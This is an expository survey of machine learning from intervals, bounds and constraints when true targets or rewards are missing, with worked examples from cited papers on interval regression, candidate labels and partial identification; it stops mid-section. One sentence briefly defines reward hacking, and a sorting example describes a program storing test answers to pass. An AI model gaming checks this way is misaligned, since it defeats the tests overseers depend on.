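# Learning from bounds and constraints when the right answers and the true reward are not available

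## What does a learner know when it has limits but no right answers?

Learning from bounds and constraints is the part of machine learning for tasks where developers have no correct outputs and no true measure of success, only limits on them. In ordinary supervised learning, developers show a model many inputs, each paired with its correct output, called the target, and adjust the model until its outputs come close to the targets. For many useful tasks, developers have no targets but may still know that a price lies between two figures, that a falling object obeys gravity, or that a program has to pass a test. A constraint is any condition that a correct output must meet. The simplest kind is a bound, which is a lower or upper limit on a number.

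### Targets, scores and constraints

Suppose a model has to value a corporate bond whose fair price is 99.65, and it outputs 98.00. A target is the correct price, 99.65, which lets the training procedure compute that the output is 1.65 too low and correct the model directly. A score is a grade for the output, say 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't show which prices would score higher, so the model has to try others and compare their scores. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, uses such scores, which are called rewards.

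A constraint rules out wrong answers. Suppose a dealer offers to buy a bond at 99.20 and sell it at 99.80, and the fair price lies between the two quotes. Then any price outside that range, such as 98.00, is wrong, even if the model has never tried it. The constraint doesn't distinguish between prices within the range, but a developer who takes the midpoint, 99.50, knows that the error is at most 0.30 without learning its exact size.

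*Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) studies regression (the prediction of numbers) when the exact targets are unseen. Each training example has an input x and an interval target, which consists of a lower bound l and an upper bound u with the unseen target y between them. When l = u for every example, this is ordinary supervised learning, and the problem moves further from that case as the intervals get wider.

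The answers or models that meet every known constraint make up the feasible set. If F is the collection of models under consideration, and constraint k requires some measured quantity g_k(f) to stay at or below a level ε_k, then the feasible set is

{ f in F : g_k(f) ≤ ε_k for every k }.

The answers that satisfy the constraints can differ a great deal in true quality, and these differences are the slack. Identification occurs when the constraints, given unlimited data, leave only the correct answer. This sometimes happens, but usually some slack remains.

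### Why the answers are missing

Many right answers are missing because of cost or timing. Pukdee and colleagues mention medical measurements that are expensive to take and sensors that record a value only once an hour. A missing value can often still be bounded. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees at two o'clock and 21 at three, and the room can warm or cool by no more than 2 degrees an hour, then the temperature at half past two was between 20 and 21.

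Other outcomes arrive too late to train on. A lender waits ten years to learn whether a borrower repays a ten-year loan, but has to price the next loan tomorrow. In bond markets the outcome may not appear for a while, because a bond can go for a period without any trade, according to *About Corporate & Agency Trade Activity Data*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. *Mid-price estimation for European corporate bonds* (Guéant and Pu, 2018) describes a market with no obvious stand-in for the market price, where a statistical model has to estimate it. A dealer there sees only the prices of its own trades, the results of the requests for quotes it answered, and composite prices from vendors such as Bloomberg.

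For robots, the missing information is usually the reward. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* that earlier experiments in the physical world relied on equipment that researchers had installed to reset the scene and measure the reward. An ordinary home has no such equipment, so a robot there has only its own cameras and sensors. Gupta and Zhu's team instead trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of the finished task from the robot's camera images during practice, and used the classifier's estimate of success as the reward.

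The older alternative, writing a reward by hand, goes wrong often enough that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) calls reward design a significant bottleneck for real-world use. Games come with a clear score, but elsewhere engineers tend to adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable, and they may end up rewarding something they did not intend.

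There are also tasks that no available supervisor can grade. A million-line program, or a proof longer than any referee will read, is either correct or not, but no one available can tell which. People can still run the program's tests or read a sample of the proof's steps. Each of these is a check, a procedure that determines whether an output meets a constraint. A program, a person or another model can perform a check.

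### What a constraint applies to

Each bond's quotes restrict only the model's price for that bond, so when a price falls outside its quotes, we can tell which output is wrong.

Some constraints apply to a group of outputs jointly. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, filmed a pillow thrown across the camera's view and trained a neural network to output its height in each frame without giving it any heights. Five heights in a row are wrong if they do not lie on a parabola with the curvature set by gravity, although no single height can be ruled out this way. Training fits the closest such parabola to five predictions, adds up the gaps between the predictions and the curve, and adjusts the network to reduce that sum. The parabola has two free numbers, a starting height and a starting speed, so the constraint leaves the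 five predictions only two ways to vary instead of five.

A constraint can also apply to an average over many cases. *Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) gives the example of doctors who know that obesity can indicate diabetes and how often that indicator is wrong. Suppose the rule "obese patients are diabetic" is wrong for at most 20% of patients. Ten patients can be assigned diagnoses in 1,024 ways, and 56 of these disagree with the rule on two patients or fewer. The constraint removes almost 95% of the possibilities, but it doesn't determine any patient's diagnosis, because each patient is diabetic in some of the 56 assignments and healthy in others.

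The coarsest kind of limit applies to a whole run of an agent, a system that takes a series of actions. One of Gupta and colleagues' tasks required a robotic hand to split four beads to either side. A pass/fail test at the end of the run checks where the beads lie. It gives one bit of information about a long series of finger movements and doesn't show which movement caused a failure. Any sequence that leaves the beads in the right places passes, however clumsy.

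### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if every correct output meets it, and sufficient if every output that meets it is correct. Some checks are both, such as multiplying two smaller numbers to verify a claimed factorisation of a large one. Most constraints in this field are only necessary. For example, a correct sorting program passes a test on three lists, but so does a program that has stored the answers for those lists.

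Stewart and Ermon encountered the difference when they moved from tracking a thrown pillow to tracking a man walking across the frame. They assumed that he walked at constant velocity over short periods, so his positions in successive frames should lie on a straight line. If the positions y₁, …, y_N meet that condition, so do λy₁ + C, …, λy_N + C for any numbers λ and C. The network could therefore double the true spread of the positions (λ = 2) or mirror them (λ = −1) and still satisfy the constraint. With λ = 0, it would output the same number for every image. This is a trivial solution, a model that meets the constraint while ignoring its input, and the network converged to it every time unless the researchers guarded against it. The pillow experiment avoided this problem because the heights had to follow a parabola with the acceleration of gravity. Constant heights would have no acceleration,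 and doubling the heights would double it, so only the offset C stayed free.

A learner trained to satisfy a necessary but not sufficient condition can also produce outputs that meet the condition without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

A constraint may also be false. Quotes go out of date, and a doctor's estimate of an error rate may be too low. A false constraint can exclude the right answer from the feasible set, and guarantees that depend on the constraint no longer hold. For instance, Arachie and Huang compute a ceiling on their classifier's error rate, but the ceiling holds only if the experts' limits on the sources are true. In experiments with incorrect limits, their classifiers still beat the sources they learned from, but that result comes from particular datasets and is not a guarantee.

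### Hard constraints and penalties

Developers can impose a constraint in two ways. A hard constraint makes violating solutions inadmissible, however well they perform otherwise. A penalty adds the constrained quantity to the loss, the number that training minimises, so that a violation costs something and a large enough gain elsewhere can pay for it. With f for the task loss, g for the constrained quantity, ε for its permitted level and c for a fixed weight, the two problems are:

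- hard constraint: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε
- fixed penalty: minimise f(x) + c·g(x)

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, and they give a small example in which no penalty weight c produces the constrained solution. The constrained problem is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.8, the best permitted point has sin(x) = 0.8 and cos(x) = 0.6. The penalised problem drops ε and minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. For any c below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where sin(x) = 1 and the constraint fails. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin(x) = 0 is far below the limit and the loss is 1 instead of 0.6. At c = 1 the two end points tie. This happens because the achievable pairs of sine and cosine form a quarter circle that bulges away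 from the origin, and a weighted sum is always smallest at one of its ends.

This failure cannot happen when the problem is convex (roughly, when its landscape is a single bowl), because a suitable c then exists under standard conditions. But training a neural network is rarely convex. How often the failure occurs in practice is harder to establish because, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, checking for it requires knowing the trade-off near ε, which amounts to solving the constrained problem first.

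They also object to tuning, because the weight c has no natural units and doesn't set a specific limit, so developers have to find it by repeated training. In an experiment that required a network to work without at least half of its parameters, finding the right weight took seven full training runs, while one run can be enough with a constrained method. Using a weight also makes accountability harder. Lowering c can relax a rule as much as raising ε from 0 to 0.05, but the change is less visible because it can pass for routine tuning.

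The Lagrangian method instead lets the weight λ change during training. After each step, λ becomes max(0, λ + η(g(x) − ε)), where η is a small step size, so it rises while the constraint is violated and falls while g(x) is below ε. On the sine example, this method recovered the right point at every level tested, but it needed a more elaborate update that damps oscillations. A constraint that holds on the training data may still fail on new data.

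Penalties remain appropriate for preferences that can be traded off against others. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount of a violation. Stewart and Ermon's remedy for the walking man worked partly this way. They rewarded the network, with weight 0.6, for spreading out its outputs and penalized it, with weight 0.8, for outputs outside the range from 0 to 10. Because the penalty had the larger weight, spreading outputs beyond that range had no net benefit.

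### Policies, rewards and returns

An agent learns how to behave. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide which actions to take. At each step, the agent receives a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the current state of the world is. The return is the total reward over a run, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. A common variant multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

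A bounded reward, as the term is used here, is one the agent never observes and knows only limits on. (Reinforcement learning papers also use the phrase for a much milder condition, in which the agent observes its rewards and they always stay within a fixed range.) If the agent knows only that an action's reward lies between 0.4 and 0.6, repeating the action does not narrow that range, and the undiscounted return over ten such steps lies between 4 and 6. A noisy reward, by contrast, varies around its true average, which the agent can recover by repeating the action often enough. A delayed reward is exact but arrives late, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it.

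Human ratings also limit what the reward function can be without identifying it. In Kharyal and colleagues' method, a person watches a run and labels it "bad", "neutral" or "good". Each label stands for a range of returns under the person's unstated reward function, and nobody has to specify where the ranges begin and end. A candidate reward function is feasible if it gives every lower-rated run a lower return than every higher-rated run. Doubling all the rewards in a feasible function produces another feasible function. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions of their training objective are exactly the feasible functions, assuming that the ratings contain no mistakes, the candidates include the person's true reward function and the ranking step is exact. Narrowing this set further requires an additional assumption, which could rule out the true function if it is wrong.

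Every method in this field raises the questions of what the limits leave open and what settles it. In the pillow experiment, the limits left open the offset, which is the height that counts as zero. For the walking man, they also left open the scale. The bonus and the penalty set it by favouring the widest spread that fits between 0 and 10, a convention with no connection to real distances. A model in use has to output something, so if a developer doesn't decide what the limits leave open, whichever solution the training procedure happens to reach first settles it.

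## When do limits pin down the right answer?

A model trained on limits can be wrong because it has seen too few examples, which more data can fix, or because the limits allow wrong answers however much data it sees.

Write F_n for the models that meet the limits on n training examples, and F_∞ for the models that would meet them on every input that can occur. A model in F_n but not in F_∞ has been lucky so far, and enough further examples will rule it out. No example will ever rule out a model in F_∞. If err(f) is a model's average error against the unseen targets, the limits identify the answer when F_∞ is not empty and

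err(f) = 0 for every f in F_∞.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound for interval targets that separates the two kinds of error. For suitable classes of models, such as two-layer neural networks with bounded weights, some terms in the bound shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data halves them. Another term doesn't shrink as n grows. It depends on the quality of the intervals and on how smooth the models are, because a smooth model's output on one input limits its outputs on neighbouring inputs.

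### Candidate labels

The clearest conditions for identification come from classification, where the answer is one of a fixed list of labels. A news photograph may show three people above a caption that lists their names without matching them to faces. Each face has a candidate set of three labels, one of which is correct. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) analysed this problem in *Learning from Partial Labels* and applied their analysis to television, where a screenplay lists the characters in a scene but doesn't show which face is whose.

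The constraint is that the correct label belongs to the candidate set. Developers can count how often a classifier's answer falls outside the set, and every such answer is wrong. They can't count the wrong answers that fall inside it. How many of those there could be depends on the ambiguity degree α, the highest chance that one particular wrong label accompanies the true one:

α = the largest value of P(z is in the candidate set | input x, true label y), over all x, all y and all wrong labels z.

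When a classifier gives a wrong label, that label lies outside the candidate set with probability at least 1 − α. So

out-of-set error ≤ true error ≤ out-of-set error / (1 − α).

If α is 0.5 and 3% of the answers fall outside their sets, the true error is between 3% and 6%. If α is 0.9, the true error could be as high as 30%, and if α is 1, the formula gives no useful upper limit.

Suppose a wrong label appears in half of the candidate sets for a face, independently each time. The chance that it appears in all of ten sets is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten sets almost always exclude it. But a wrong label that appears every time is never excluded. For example, if two characters share every scene, we can't use the screenplay to work out which face belongs to which character, however many episodes it covers.

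Small candidate sets are therefore not always the most informative. With ten possible labels, α is 1/3 if each set contains the true label and three wrong ones drawn uniformly at random from the other nine. But α is 1 if each set contains the true label and just one wrong label that is always the same for a given true label.

A few unusual cases can also push α close to 1. To handle them, Cour and colleagues set aside a fraction δ of the cases and add δ to the ceiling on the true error. For example, if α is 0.2 for the remaining cases, δ is 0.05 and the out-of-set error is 4%, the true error is at most 0.04/0.8 + 0.05, or 10%. On 16 episodes of the series *Lost*, their method named characters with 6% error when there were 8 possible names and 13% when there were 32.

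Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, proved that α below 1 is enough for learning. With enough data, a learner that picks the classifier whose answers fall outside the given sets least often will reach any accuracy short of perfection. The proof assumes that the candidates include a perfect classifier and that the class of classifiers has limited flexibility. It requires more data as ambiguity increases. The leading factor in the formula for the amount of data is about 2.4 times as large at α = 0.5 as it is with ordinary labels, and about 13.5 times as large at α = 0.9.

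A photograph usually has only one caption, so the evidence against a wrong name has to come from other photographs of the same person. That evidence helps only if the model treats similar faces alike. Cour and colleagues give the example of two faces with candidate sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If the faces look nearly the same, label 1 is the natural answer for both, but if they look different, the candidate sets don't determine either label.

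Identification depends on the class of models as well as on the limits. Liu and Dietterich describe a case where a wrong label always accompanies the true one, which makes α equal to 1, but the problem is still learnable because no classifier in the class confuses those two labels. Their more general condition requires every wrong classifier's out-of-set error to be at least some fixed fraction of its true error. If even one wrong classifier has an out-of-set error of zero, no data can rule it out, and a learner that only minimises out-of-set error may choose it.

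For photographs with several faces, they also give a condition that developers can check without knowing any correct match. For every pair of names A and B, some captions must include A without B, and some B without A. If a large collection lacks such captions for some pair, developers know the model may confuse those two people. The condition relies on the assumption that a face's appearance depends only on whose face it is, not on who else is in the picture.

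Numeric targets rarely meet the ambiguity condition. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if every interval extends a distance r on either side of the target y, then y + r/2 always lies inside it, so α is 1. Repeated intervals for the same target narrow the range only if their endpoints vary. If the target is 10, the intervals [9, 14] and [5, 10.5] together narrow the range to [9, 10.5], but a thousand copies of [9, 11] still leave [9, 11]. Failing to identify the exact target matters less in regression than in classification, because a close prediction is often good enough.

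### Partial identification

Economists have long studied partial identification, which is what can be learned about a quantity when data and assumptions narrow it to a range instead of a single value. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the modern programme to Charles Manski, who asked in 1989 how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, but interviewers could find only some of the original sample again.

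Suppose they find 60 people out of 100, and 42 of them, or 70%, have homes. If none of the missing 40 has a home, the overall share is 0.42, and if all of them do, it is 0.82. For any outcome between 0 and 1, with a share p of cases seen and a mean m among them, the limits are

p·m ≤ overall mean ≤ p·m + (1 − p).

The width of the range is 1 − p, the share of missing cases, so it does not depend on sample size. If the interviewers start with 10,000 people and find 6,000, and the mean among those found is the same, the range still runs from 0.42 to 0.82.

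A larger sample makes the two ends of the range more certain. For this yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of the lower end (its typical sampling error) is about 0.05 with 100 people and 0.005 with 10,000. Statisticians therefore put a confidence interval around the range, as *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* describes, and only the added margin shrinks as the sample grows. The interviewers have to find more of the missing people to narrow the range itself. If they found 90 of every 100, the range would be 0.10 wide.

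They could also assume that the missing people resemble the ones they found. The answer would then be exactly 0.70, but the extra precision would come entirely from an assumption that cannot be disproved with the data. Molinari describes a practice that makes this visible, in which researchers first report what the data alone imply, then add assumptions and show how much each one narrows the range. Sometimes the wide range is enough to give a funder an answer, as it is here if the funder requires a success rate of at least 40%, but not if the requirement is 50%.

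Applying limits one at a time can also make a range wider than the evidence warrants. In one of Molinari's examples, two thirds of the outcomes are visible and spread evenly between 0 and 3. For each threshold, the data limit the share of the population below it. Molinari constructs a distribution that respects the limit at every threshold but puts only 1/9 of the population between 1 and 2. This distribution is impossible because the visible cases in that range already make up 2/9 of the population. Only a calculation that uses all the limits jointly would exclude it.

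Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, extended the approach to surveys that record wealth or income in brackets. When the bracketed variable is the outcome, its mean lies between the average lower end and the average upper end of the brackets. When it is an input, they assume that the expected outcome always rises (or always falls) with it, and that the bracket adds no information once the exact value is known. Suppose households with wealth between $50,000 and $100,000 spend $20,000 a year on average, and those between $100,000 and $200,000 spend $30,000. If spending rises with wealth, a household with exactly $100,000 spends between $20,000 and $30,000 on average, regardless of where households fall within their brackets.

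### A few labels and a constraint

A constraint that leaves many answers open can replace many labels if it is combined with a few real ones. Daumé (2009), in *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training*, describes this with what he calls the hints model, and applies it to finding the names of people, organisations and places in text. He had some sentences with the names marked and a larger set with only the grammar marked. Two rules connect names and grammar: every proper noun belongs to a name, and every name lies inside a noun phrase.

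A constraint is correct in this model if the true outputs satisfy it on every input that can occur. A rule that accepts everything is correct too, so a useful constraint must also discriminate, which means that it rejects most of what an early, poor predictor produces:

discrimination = 1 / P(the early predictor's output satisfies the constraint).

Developers first train the early predictor on the labelled sentences. They then run it on the unlabelled sentences, keep only the outputs that satisfy the constraint, add them to the training data as if they were true labels, and train again. They can repeat this cycle any number of times.

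This can work because a right output always passes a correct constraint, so filtering removes only wrong ones. The share of right outputs among those that pass is the original share multiplied by the discrimination. Suppose the early predictor gets 30% of sentences right and 40% of its outputs pass. The discrimination is then 2.5, and 75% of the sentences that developers keep are right. A rule that accepts everything would leave that share at 30%.

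Daumé's two rules don't distinguish between types of name, so a model could swap "person" and "organisation" throughout and still satisfy both. A few labelled sentences are enough to supply that distinction, because a model that made the swap would get their labels wrong.

Daumé proves that a task learnable from plentiful, somewhat noisy labels is also learnable using a constraint, under three conditions. The constraint must be correct, the early predictor must carry some information about the truth, and the discrimination must be at least 2(K − 1), where K is the number of possible outputs. For a 26-word sentence with nine possible tags per word, K is about 10²⁵. A version that counts errors word by word lowers the required discrimination to 416 for the same sentence.

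Daumé's experiment falls short of even that. He reports a discrimination of 41.6, but his own counts suggest about 2.8 by the definition, since 3,145 of 8,936 sentences passed. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result, but the method did help. Starting from 3,500 labelled sentences, using both rules raised the F-score (a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed names and false ones) from 50.8 to 58.9. The proper-noun rule alone raised it to 58.1, and the noun-phrase rule alone, which discriminates less, raised it to 54.5. In further tests with 100 to 1,600 labelled sentences, Daumé compared the method with self-training, which retrains a model on its own outputs without the constraint. His method did significantly better in 24 of 35 comparisons and never did significantly worse.

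A constraint can also remove the models that developers want to keep. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies limits on how a model reaches its answers, such as a rule that it should ignore the background of an image. The paper's error bound compares the trained model with the best model that satisfies the constraint, which may be worse than the best model overall. If the best model has an error of 5% but violates the constraint, and the best permitted model has an error of 9%, more data cannot bring the error below 9%. The constraint may still help when labels are scarce, because choosing well among fewer models takes less data.

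### False limits

Suppose the truth is 10, and two sources give the intervals [4, 8] and [6, 9]. Their intersection, [6, 8], is narrower than either interval but doesn't contain 10. A developer who takes the midpoint, 7, will calculate that the error is at most 1, when it is actually 3. If both intervals had contained 10, as [5, 12] and [8, 14] do, their intersection would be [8, 12], which is twice as wide but contains the truth.

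Candidate labels fail in a similar way. If each set omits the true label 10% of the time, independently, the true label appears in all ten sets with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A learner that rejects any label missing from even one set would discard the true label in the other 65% of cases. Liu and Dietterich assume that every set contains the true label, and they leave noisy candidate sets to future work.

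A small feasible set can even be a sign that the limits are false. If an error in one source moves its interval away from another source's interval, the overlap shrinks until it disappears, so it is smallest just before the conflict becomes visible. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) describes the same problem in statistical inference, where a false model can produce an empty confidence region or a misleadingly small one, and calls the small one arguably worse.

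Limits can pin down a wrong answer even when every interval is true, if the assumption about the model is false. Suppose the target is x², and a developer knows it to within 0.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The intervals are [−0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5] and [3.5, 4.5]. If the developer assumes a straight line, only −0.5 + 2x passes through all three. The limits seem to have identified the answer, but the line is off by 0.5 at each of the three points, and at x = 3 it gives 5.5 when the true value is 9. If the intervals were slightly narrower, no line would fit, and the developer could see that the assumption was false. Molinari reports a more general result from Ponomareva and Tamer, who showed that curved data can make the feasible set for a linear model misleadingly small.

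An empty feasible set proves that at least one limit or assumption is false, but not which one. If a third source adds the true interval [9, 11] to [4, 8] and [6, 9], no value satisfies all three. A third source that shared the first two sources' error and stated [5, 8] would have seemed to confirm them. Some assumptions can never produce a conflict. For example, the assumption that missing people resemble those whom interviewers found always gives a single number, whether it is true or false. Molinari, following Manski, calls such assumptions non-refutable.

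With limited data, sampling error can also make a feasible set look empty. Statistical tests therefore reject the model only when the data violate its constraints by more than chance would explain. A slightly wrong model can pass such a test and produce a small confidence region, which researchers may mistake for precision.

Leaving out some of the limits can hide a conflict. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) shows that when the full set of limits is contradictory, two researchers who each use a looser version of it can reach tight but incompatible answers from the same data. With the three intervals above, a researcher who uses only [4, 8] and [6, 9] concludes that the answer lies between 6 and 8, while another who uses only [6, 9] and [9, 11] concludes that it is exactly 9. Both are wrong, and they would have to combine all three intervals to find out.

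Some statisticians have developed methods that always return an answer, even when no value fits the data completely. These methods report a pseudo-true value or set, which is roughly the values that fit best. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) proposes a version that doesn't depend on which inequalities a researcher uses to express the model. The confidence guarantee covers the pseudo-true values, which can differ from the truth.

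Another approach, which Molinari credits to Masten and Poirier, is to loosen the limits just enough to make them compatible and report every answer that results. For the three intervals, this means raising the first source's upper limit of 8, lowering the third source's lower limit of 9, or both, until the two limits meet. The resulting answers run from 8 to 9 and still exclude 10, because two of the three sources were wrong by more than the smallest loosening could correct.

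## How is a predictor trained on intervals?

When developers have only an interval, they can't compute a prediction's error, but they can compute the smallest and largest values it could have. *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of the footballer Pelé at 58. Someone who doesn't know his age can judge from his face that he is between 40 and 70. If a model predicts that he is 35, its error is at least 5 years (if he is 40) and at most 35 years (if he is 70). Developers can use either number as a training loss.

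### The nearest and farthest possible targets

The smallest possible error is the projection loss. It is zero for a prediction inside the interval, and outside the interval it is the distance to the nearer end. With absolute error, this is

projection loss = max(0, l − f(x)) + max(0, f(x) − u).

Cheng and colleagues began with a simpler loss, which counts the predictions that fall outside their intervals. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a small change in a prediction usually leaves this count unchanged, so it gives no direction for improvement. The projection loss instead falls steadily as a prediction approaches its interval. Pukdee and colleagues extend it to other measures of error, such as squared error.

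Another way to use an interval is to treat both ends as targets and average the two distances. With absolute error, the average is

(|f(x) − l| + |f(x) − u|)/2 = projection loss + (u − l)/2.

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so this approach and the projection loss have the same solution. The average squared distance to the ends is lowest at the midpoint, so using squared error amounts to training on midpoints. Cheng and colleagues found that the absolute version clearly outperformed the squared one.

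The largest possible error is the worst-case loss, which is the distance to the farther end of the interval. If a model outputs 45 for Pelé, the farther end is 70, so the worst-case loss is 25. The midpoint is 55, which is 10 away from the prediction, and half the interval's width is 15. These add up to 25, and the same sum works for any prediction, because the midpoint always lies between the prediction and the farther end:

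worst-case loss = |f(x) − (l + u)/2| + (u − l)/2.

Half the width is again a constant, so minimising the worst-case loss means training on the midpoints as if they were the targets. This justifies a common shortcut. Cheng and colleagues also justify it by showing that, if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the midpoint is wrong by a quarter of the width on average, and either end by half. For Pelé's interval, these average errors are 7.5 and 15 years. Worst-case and midpoint training are equivalent only for absolute error. The squared worst-case loss has an extra term, the width times the distance from the midpoint, so wide intervals influence the model more than narrow ones.

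If the interval contains the target, the true error lies between the two losses, so the losses also help to judge a finished model without labels.

### How smoothness narrows an interval

Both losses treat each interval separately, but a model's predictions for similar inputs are usually related. Pukdee and colleagues describe this relation with a limit m on how fast the model's output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant:

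|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ m · (distance between x and x′).

Suppose f(0) lies in [2, 10] and f(1) lies in [7, 9]. If f changes by at most 1 per unit, f(0) is within 1 of f(1), so it must lie in [6, 10]. If f changes by at most 0.5 per unit, f(0) must lie in [6.5, 9.5]. The interval at 1 therefore narrows the interval at 0 from a width of 8 to 4 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Each training input x′ limits f(x) to between l′ − m·d and u′ + m·d, where [l′, u′] is the interval at x′, d is the distance between x and x′, and m is the smoothness limit. The narrowed interval at x runs from the highest of these lower limits to the lowest of the upper limits. Developers don't have to calculate it, because any model that obeys the smoothness limit and passes through all the original intervals also passes through the narrowed ones.

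Smoothness can't narrow every set of intervals. Suppose each interval extends exactly 2 on either side of its target. The true function raised by 2 everywhere fits every interval and is just as smooth as the original, so if the model class includes it, no amount of smoothing will exclude it. Narrowing requires intervals that differ in width or in where the target lies within them.

A model trained on a finite number of examples may also miss some intervals on new inputs. Smoothness limits how far it can miss, because a prediction that is much too low at one input forces nearby predictions to be too low, which raises the average projection loss, η. For any distance τ, let P be the share of inputs whose lower limits on f(x) come within τ of the highest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that f(x) can fall below its narrowed interval by at most τ + η/P. For example, if η is 0.01 and a tenth of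 the inputs have lower limits within 0.2 of the highest, f(x) can be at most 0.2 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.3 too low. The same argument applies to the upper end.

### The error bound, term by term

In what researchers call the realisable case, the true function is one of the models under consideration. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the projection loss on n examples then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any τ above zero,

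average error ≤ W + τ + (D/√n + M·√(ln(1/δ)/n)) · Γ(τ).

W is the average width of the narrowed intervals. At each input, the true value and the output of any model that fits all the intervals both lie within the narrowed interval, so they can differ by at most its width. If the narrowed interval is [6, 10], the true value could be 6 while the model outputs 10. More examples of the same kind do not reduce W.

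The rest of the formula covers predictions that miss their narrowed intervals. D reflects how flexible the model class is, and M is the largest possible projection loss. Γ(τ) is the average of 1/P over all inputs, using the smaller of the shares for the lower and upper limits. It is large when few inputs place tight limits on the others. A smaller τ makes Γ(τ) larger, because fewer inputs come that close.

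Suppose the expression in brackets is 0.05 and Γ(0.1) is 20. This part of the bound is then 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.1. With a hundred times as many examples, the expression in brackets falls to 0.005 and this part falls to 0.2. With still more data, the bound holds for smaller and smaller values of τ, and in the limit only W remains.

W is zero if the intervals have an ambiguity degree below 1. Cheng and colleagues had already proved that, under this condition, the projection loss leads to the correct model in the realisable case. The newer bound also covers intervals that never narrow to a single value.

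### When no model is exactly right

Usually the class contains no perfect model. Let E be the average error of the best model in it. With unlimited data, Pukdee and colleagues' bound becomes

average error ≤ E + W + 2τ + 2E·Γ(τ).

If E is 0.1 and Γ(0.5) is 4, the error can be as large as W + 1.9 under this bound, even though some model in the class has an error of 0.1. More data can't improve this, because the projection loss can be lower for a model with a larger error. Suppose the target is 10 and the interval is [2, 10]. A model that outputs 3 has a projection loss of 0 and an error of 7, while a model that outputs 11 has a projection loss of 1 and an error of 1, so training would choose the first.

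This is also why requiring too much smoothness hurts. Suppose the true values in the earlier example are f(0) = 6 and f(1) = 7. A limit of 1 per unit allows both. A limit of 0.5 per unit narrows the interval at 0 to [6.5, 9.5], which excludes the true value of 6. Lowering m therefore reduces W but can increase E, which the bound multiplies by 1 + 2Γ(τ).

Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on five public datasets. They used networks whose layers cannot stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplied the output by m. The networks predicted poorly on every dataset when m was very small. Accuracy improved as m increased, but on some datasets it fell again when m became too large. They also computed an estimate from the data by dividing the difference between two targets by the distance between their inputs and taking the 95th percentile of these ratios. The best m was always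 higher than this estimate. Someone who has only intervals can't compute the estimate, and Pukdee and colleagues recommend tuning m on held-out data.

They also measured how much the intervals narrow by training ten networks from different random starting points and recording the lowest and highest prediction for each input. The original intervals were 45 wide on average. The range between the ten predictions was much smaller, even when m was far above the estimate, and it shrank further as m decreased. Ten networks may not show the full range of feasible predictions, so this method probably overstates the narrowing.

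### Limiting the worst case

The ordinary worst-case loss assumes the most damaging target in every interval, even if no model in the class could produce all those targets together. Pukdee and colleagues propose a variant that considers only the targets that some feasible model g could produce:

minimise over f the largest average of |f(x) − g(x)| over all feasible g.

In the realisable case, the true function is one of these feasible models, so the quantity is still an upper bound on the error; it is also never larger than the average of the ordinary worst-case loss.

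Suppose the true answer is the same number for every input, and the model also outputs one number for all inputs. Input A has the interval [−100, 1] and input B has [−1, 2], so a constant that fits both must be between −1 and 1. The restricted worst-case method chooses 0, which is off by at most 1 whichever of those constants is true. The projection loss is zero for all of them, so training with it could stop at −1 when the true answer is 1, an error of 2.

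Training on the midpoints, −49.5 for A and 0.5 for B, can do much worse. If A and B are equally common, every constant between the midpoints gives the same total absolute error. Pukdee and colleagues use the one halfway between them, −24.5, in their proof, but they could have chosen any other, including the correct answer. If A is even slightly more common than B, however, the single best constant is −49.5. Widening A's interval can make the error arbitrarily large, while the restricted method still outputs 0.

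The restricted method is hard to compute because finding the worst feasible model is a training problem of its own. One approximation trains two networks together. The first learns to match the second, while the second learns to differ from the first as much as possible, with a penalty for predictions outside the intervals. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Another approximation uses pseudo-labels, which are the outputs of trained models used in place of targets. Pukdee and colleagues train five networks with the projection loss from different random starts and use them to approximate the whole feasible set. They then train a final network to minimise either its largest distance from any of the five or its average distance from all of them. Both options take about six times as much computation as training one network. The average is easier to optimise, but it does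 not protect against the worst case. With absolute error, it pulls each prediction towards the median of the five pseudo-labels.

### Which loss did best

To compare the methods, Pukdee and colleagues took datasets with known targets and replaced each target y with the interval

[y − pq, y + (1 − p)q],

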